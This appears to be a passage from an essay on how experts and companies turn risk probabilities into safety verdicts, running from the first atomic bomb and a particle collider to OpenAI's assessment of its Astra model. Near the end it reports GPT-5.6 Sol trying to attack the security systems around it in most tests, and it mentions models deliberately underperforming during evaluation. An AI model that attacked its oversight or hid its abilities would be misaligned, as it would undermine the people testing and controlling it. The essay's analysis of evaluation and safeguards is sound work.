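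Marcus offers no number. He can't think of a realistic scenario in which AI kills literally everyone, but he distrusts arguments based on what people fail to imagine, and he worries more about disasters that kill at least 1 per cent of the population. He praises Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, for telling an audience that her estimate was 19 per cent that morning and might change the next day. He thinks even rough estimates can help policymakers, and that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction".

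### Declining to give a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

The first method is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

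The second way to reach a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, though nobody has recorded one, by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts with the help of physics and data from nuclear tests. No comparable theory exists for technical progress or for how people govern AI, and advanced AI depends on both.

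That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which others might trust if she had a good record. But a record barely shows whether she exaggerates the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the other is better would require on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic rule.

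They add that the logarithmic rule encourages high answers, because it imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then occurs. A forecaster with a wide range will therefore lean towards its upper end. More exactly, according to a footnote, she does best by reporting the mean of her range, although her "true belief" might be closer to the median. For Steel's sort of expert, who spreads her confidence evenly over orders of magnitude from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the mean is about 2 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because someone who wants to minimise expected losses needs the mean.

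The case against numbers also includes a judgment about which error is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set this possibility aside because the people calling for governments to restrict freedom rely on high estimates. They think this makes the burden of evidence asymmetric, and they would scrutinise low estimates just as hard if anyone used those to justify restrictions. This is close to Rudner's fourth premise, with wrongful restriction as the more serious mistake. They base the asymmetry on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster could accept this principle without changing her own credence, because it concerns which probabilities a government may act on.

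The usual reply is that people can't avoid the question by refusing to answer it. Carlsmith writes that, so far as we care about the future and can influence it, our actions will often express "bets" about it even without explicit forecasts. If a government would restrict AI at a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe but leaves it unrestricted, it acts as though the probability were lower. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly complains that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

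The reply doesn't prove that every government secretly has a probability, since a government might follow a rule that requires none. Narayanan and Kapoor propose such a rule, which is to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. But they also oppose restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase existential risk. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. If nobody can say how large the risk is, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and the chosen policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high.

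### Warnings without a number

Some of the best-known claims about AI catastrophe contain no probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many leading researchers and company heads signed it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject its substance but call it "admirably blunt", since people would interpret a number in very different ways anyway. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

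The statement is a verdict, like the claim in Field's survey that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The signatures show only that each signatory's credence was above whatever threshold they thought appropriate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it is conditional on someone building superhuman AI. A person who was 95 per cent sure of the claim, and who saw a 60 per cent chance that someone would build such a system, would put the probability of death by this route at 57 per cent.

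An author might choose such a blunt title because his credence is close to 1, or because he thinks a hedged warning would be ignored and silence would be the worse mistake. The first reason may be enough to explain Yudkowsky's choice. Marcus reports that Yudkowsky seems to put the probability of extinction near 100 per cent, and someone that confident would accept the title's claim at almost any probability threshold. If someone with a credence of 60 per cent chose the same title, the explanation would have to include what he hoped to achieve with it.

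### Reasons about truth and reasons about effects

One way to sort the reasons people give for changing an estimate is to ask whether each reason would still count if the expert wrote the estimate in a diary that nobody would read or act on. Hinton's reason would still count, because his colleagues would be just as likely to have noticed something he missed. So would Carlsmith's, because he would still have spent his time among unusually worried people and have reason to correct for it. A wish to alert the public, or to avoid sounding like a crank, would not count. Neither would the motive that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in parts of the AI safety community, where they think a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. That motive also differs from Rudner's, because the speaker is trying to avoid a loss of standing, not harm to the public.

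Doubt about one's own reasoning is a legitimate reason to change a probability, but an observer can easily mistake it for fear. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that when a risk is improbable but grave, the chance of an error in one's own assessment often dominates the estimate. Suppose an argument convinces an expert that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, but she is only 90 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and without it she would say 10 per cent. Her overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 per cent. Allowing for error raises her figure more than tenfold, regardless of how much harm the error would do. The same adjustment lowers the figure for someone who starts at 95 per cent.

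The sorting applies to the reasons people state, and a reason about truth can serve another motive. The blogger had a sound reason to defer less to superforecasters, since they had badly underestimated progress in AI, but he might have looked harder for that reason because he had become more worried. If someone checks the records only of forecasters who disagree with her, each correction may be justified while her overall estimate still drifts towards what she fears or hopes.

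These accounts do not mention the costs of error, but that is only weak evidence that those costs had no effect. People who publish their reasoning mostly think that a probability should follow the evidence, so they tend to describe their reasoning in those terms. They may also not know what influenced them. Carlsmith noticed the influence of his mood but could not have said how much of his 5 per cent was due to it, and Hinton gave two different explanations of the same range within about a year.

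An expert could make her account more informative by choosing her adjustments before she multiplies anything, so that she can't pick them for the answer they produce. She could also report her probability at each stage, including the one she would have given before hearing anyone else's.

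## How companies and official assessments reach safety verdicts

An expert can state a p(doom) and leave others to act on it. People responsible for testing a bomb, switching on a particle collider or releasing an AI model must also decide whether to go ahead. They often justify the decision with a verdict, such as "safe" or "below the threshold", rather than a probability. Rudner's argument ought to fit such verdicts better than survey answers, and he suggested one of these cases himself.

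### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also asked why they had not demanded a higher probability, and whether anyone had consciously considered the matter in this form.

The fear was that the heat of the bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, as saying that Robert Oppenheimer had considered the possibility by 1942. The best-known calculation is in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller completed in August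 1946, 13 months after the first test. Konopinski and Teller had written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943.

The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion would produce energy with the rate at which hot air would lose it as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they treated every collision between two nitrogen nuclei as a reaction, and they left out uncertain effects that might have weakened the reaction. They presumably took this care because of the harm an error could do. Because they said openly that their choices overstated the danger, a reader can infer that the true margin of safety was probably wider than the calculated one.

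Pessimistic inputs could not protect them against a mistake in the argument itself. Near the end, they mention a remote possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they call further work highly desirable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on the safety of physics experiments, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds the report's argument convincing but points out that it neither estimates the probability of catastrophe nor provides anything from which to derive one.

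In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. By her account, Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. By the threshold formula, someone with this limit thinks destroying the world is about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at the limit corresponds to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

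If the story is accurate, it answers Rudner's first and third questions, and Compton is almost a textbook example of the scientist Rudner describes. But it is doubtful that anyone calculated such a figure. Kent can't see how a meaningful calculation could have produced it. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

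Bethe denied that the scientists had weighed a probability. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Compton's figure in a warning about nuclear weapons, and Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the first test. According to Time, however, he had told a Senate committee soon after the war only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". If he remembered his certainty correctly, he understated it to the committee, perhaps out of ordinary scientific caution.

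Someone as certain as Bethe would judge the test safe at almost any ratio of the costs of error, so his verdict doesn't show how he weighed them. The stakes matter more to the verdict of someone with some doubt. In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His objection was about how certain the experts ought to be, so a better calculation would answer it only if it made them certain enough.

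### A verdict withdrawn at a particle collider

Physicists faced a similar decision around 2000, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States started operating. Some people feared that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. Wit Busza and three colleagues reviewed the danger for the laboratory, and Arnon Dar and two others wrote a separate assessment. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think the process impossible. They also argued that if collisions of this kind were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Moon or made stars explode more often than they do.

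The astronomical argument gives an upper bound on the risk, so the true risk could be anything below that, including zero. Kent suggests testing a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. The table applies this test to the collider's planned ten years of operation, using his figure of 6 billion for the world population.

| Assessment | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
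|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and his colleagues gave bounds ten times weaker than these and wrote that even the two more cautious ones left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. This moved them towards the role Jeffrey recommends, although they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient to exclude a catastrophe.

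Kent thinks the revision was scientifically adequate but worries that, as far as he knows, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again. He understands that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original reassurances. Jeffrey's division of labour requires someone else to make the decision that scientists hand over, but apparently nobody else reconsidered it after the scientists withdrew part of their verdict.

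Kent also estimates what limit would have been consistent with existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for accidents that would typically kill about five people. A consistent limit on the risk of killing 6 billion people would be about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. If future generations count too, Kent's rough calculation lowers the limit to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. He accepts that people may dispute such figures, and that the benefits of an experiment could justify a higher risk. He mainly proposes that society agree on acceptable limits in advance, with advice from experts who have no stake in the experiment.

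### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price applies similar reasoning to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticizes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses other risks. He objects that the editors lacked the expertise or certainty needed to dismiss so grave a possibility, though he doesn't claim that the doomsday will happen.

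Price supports the principle with Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts. A hospital admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A court takes more care to avoid convicting an innocent person than to avoid acquitting a guilty one. Price concludes that whoever wants to set aside the risk from AI has a heavier burden of proof than whoever wants to investigate it.

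His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned months earlier that rubber seals called O-rings might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed with them, but gave way after NASA officials reacted with contempt, one of them asking whether they should wait until April.

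The *Challenger* disaster supports Price's advice to listen to one's safety experts, but it is weaker evidence for a low bar. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. People who disagree by a factor of 1,000 can reach opposite verdicts even if they weigh the crew's lives equally. The engineers thought the danger was considerable, so they did not need an especially low bar to oppose the launch.

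Price uses commercial aviation as a rough guide for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He regards this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. By this standard, a p(doom) can matter even if it is inaccurate. If the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent were 1,000 times too high, the true figure would still be 500 times Price's limit.

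Price anticipates an objection known as Pascal's mugging. Suppose an unarmed stranger threatens to do something terrible unless you hand over your wallet. You hardly believe him, but he can always describe a disaster so large that the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. Likewise, a principle that takes small probabilities of huge disasters seriously seems to prohibit almost any action, if somebody can think of a large enough disaster.

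Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that, in practice, decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, which would exclude the mugger. He adds that the objection is not really relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The appeal to expertise is sensible but doesn't remove the theoretical problem, since a large enough threat can outweigh even a very small credence. His point about AI is stronger, though it relies on experts' numbers, some of which vary with the wording of the question.

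The principle lowers the threshold for taking a risk seriously without changing its probability, so Jeffrey could accept it. Price goes slightly further when he recommends scepticism towards people who are overly dismissive of AI risk, even if they are experts. High stakes mean that a dismissive expert needs to be extremely sure before anyone acts on her view, but they aren't evidence that her reasons are bad. A listener who gives her reasons less weight because of the stakes has let the stakes alter the probability.

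The probability of catastrophe needed to justify an action also depends, as Jeffrey would insist, on the action. Research costs little, so even a small probability can justify funding it. Halting AI development for decades might mean forgoing medical treatments that would have saved many lives, so it requires a higher probability.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for judging the company's own models for risks of "severe harm", which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

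A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The definition specifies what a model must be able to do, but OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a model can do it. According to the framework, test results inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The costs of error helped to determine the capability levels, since OpenAI chose them because severe harm might follow if a model reached them. This resembles Audi's suggestion of a standard fixed in advance, but OpenAI has fixed only a standard of capability. It must still decide in each case whether the evidence is "strong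 enough", in Rudner's phrase.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as High before it was sure the model had reached that level. It did so as a precaution with ChatGPT agent in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. Treating a model as High means choosing safeguards for it, which a company can do without believing that the model has reached the level.

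In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same problem one level higher with a model called Astra. Its statements changed over less than four weeks.

| Date | What OpenAI stated about the Critical level | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached it | Preliminary evaluations and expert assessments |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" it | Preliminary evidence |
| 1 September | Astra meets it | Further tests and expert-led attacks on well-protected software |

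The first statement comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the second from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By saying "cannot rule out", OpenAI refuses to accept that Astra is below the level but doesn't commit itself to the claim that Astra is above it. Suppose OpenAI would declare a model below Critical only if it were at least 99 per cent sure, and Critical only if it were at least 90 per cent sure. "Cannot rule out" would then fit any probability between 1 and 90 per cent that Astra is Critical.

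OpenAI gave no probability on 7 August and did not explain its wording by comparing the harm of missing a Critical model with the harm of delaying a less capable one. It did pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and evaluation. These steps make sense if missing a Critical model is much worse, but they could also make sense if OpenAI already thought it quite probable that Astra was Critical.

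The intermediate wording also had a practical advantage. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model found to be Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. It should start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and use extreme caution with a model forecast to become Critical. Saying that it could not rule out the Critical level let OpenAI take precautions while the evidence was incomplete and continue work that met the new requirements. A company that had to choose between "Critical" and "not Critical" might have been tempted to wait for more evidence.

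OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final verdict. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

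This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the definition covers many critical systems and flaws of every severity, while the published examples cover only a browser, an operating system and one browser component. OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere, and it says only that its investigation as a whole led to that conclusion. The inference may well be sound. If it is wrong, Astra gets more protection than it needs, which is less harmful than getting too little. A company that followed Rudner would therefore accept the inference on less evidence than it would require for the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's publications don't show whether it reasoned this way or simply found the evidence convincing.

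OpenAI's testing rules favour overestimating a model's ability over underestimating it. The company tests a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as the minimum the model can do. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework allows a cautious upper estimate of its ability. Konopinski and his colleagues handled unknown quantities in much the same way. Readers who know these rules can correct for them, at least roughly, but nobody outside the company can correct for its holistic judgment.

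### Whether the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's second verdict, reached on 1 September, was that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm for release under its framework. If this verdict is wrong, the public is exposed to attack, whereas wrongly calling a model Critical makes OpenAI too careful. A cautious company should therefore need less evidence to call a model Critical than to call its safeguards sufficient.

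OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Other safeguards are supposed to catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

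Even a perfect score doesn't rule out risk. If a model makes no such attempt in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Tests also can't show how the model will behave in situations nobody thought to include. A company needs some idea of how much remaining risk it will accept, and "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify an amount. If an attack would kill 5,000 people, a remaining probability of 1 in 1,000 amounts to five expected deaths. The framework does not state whether that would be low enough. When the framework appeared, ailabwatch similarly objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment.

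The framework says OpenAI may require less of its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This could be reasonable under the threshold formula, because an inadequate safeguard at OpenAI does less additional harm once attackers can use a rival's model. If that lowered the ratio of error costs from 99 to 9, the credence needed to call the safeguards sufficient would fall from 99 to 90 per cent, and the same safeguards could pass without any new evidence that they work.

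OpenAI is more explicit about error costs when it describes how the safeguards treat users. It expects them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. It accepts these false alarms to prevent misuse. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Both choices openly apply Rudner's reasoning, and the varying limits follow Jeffrey's advice to make a separate decision for each use.

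### What a company's verdict reveals

Jeffrey could answer that none of this makes OpenAI a scientist of Rudner's kind, because the company also decides what to do with the models it assesses. When it rates Astra as Critical, it commits itself to certain precautions, so the verdict is as much a choice of action, in de Finetti's sense, as a claim about the model. Even its wording on the safeguards applies only to release under its own framework.

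On this reading, an outsider can infer something from the verdict about how the company weighs the two kinds of error, but only by assuming a value for p, the company's credence that a model is Critical. The threshold formula implies that precautions are worthwhile only when missing a Critical model would be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a needless delay.

If OpenAI thought on 7 August that there was a 2 per cent chance the model was Critical, its precautions imply that it considered missing a Critical model at least 49 times as bad as a needless delay. At 30 per cent, a ratio of 2.3 would have been enough, and at 60 per cent it could have thought the delay was the worse mistake. The public saw the precautions but didn't know what probability OpenAI had assigned or how it weighed the two mistakes.

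The company sets the costs in this calculation, and other people may weigh them differently. OpenAI loses revenue and time if it holds back a harmless model, whereas most victims of a cyberattack would be strangers. A company that counts its own losses in full and other people's only in part will use a lower ratio than the public would choose. OpenAI's internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge it, and his reasons apply here too.

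### Publishing a probability beside the verdict

On 7 August OpenAI could have given its probability that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September its probability of severe harm despite the safeguards. Governments and customers could then have applied their own thresholds, and could have seen whether the evidence or OpenAI's threshold had changed. If OpenAI's estimate had risen from 30 to 95 per cent between the two dates, new tests would explain the new verdict, whereas an estimate that stayed at 60 per cent would mean that OpenAI had changed its threshold.

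Outsiders could also check whether the probabilities were accurate. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after the event, but a claim about what a model can do is often testable within months. If independent evaluators had confirmed that Astra was Critical, a forecast of 30 per cent would have received a Brier penalty of 0.49 and one of 70 per cent a penalty of 0.09. Comparing forecasts with the evaluators' findings over many models would show whether a company tended to underestimate its systems. The evaluators would have to be independent, because a company that judged its own forecasts could adjust the verdict to improve its score.

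Developers have understandable reasons to resist publishing a probability. When Dar and his colleagues published a bound of 1 in 50 million, Kent multiplied it by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called such multiplication "absurd". Kent's arithmetic was correct, provided the result is read as an upper limit. But a company that admitted to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster killing thousands could expect journalists, and perhaps lawyers after an accident, to do the same calculation, while a competitor that wrote only "sufficiently minimized" would give them no number to multiply.

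People can also keep using a number after its justification is gone. Dudley was still using Compton's figure of three in a million 16 years after the interview, although the physicists who had done the calculations denied that their work supported any such number. A developer might honestly believe that its tests don't yield a probability, and that inventing one would mislead people more than a careful description would. It could still publish a range and the assumptions behind each end, as Busza and his colleagues did with their bounds.

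Publishing probabilities would also expose disagreements that a single verdict hides, such as one between the people who tested a model and the people who approved its release. NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, and Feynman reported the gap only after *Challenger* was lost. If a company recorded both groups' probabilities before each release, its board could see such a gap in time to ask about it.
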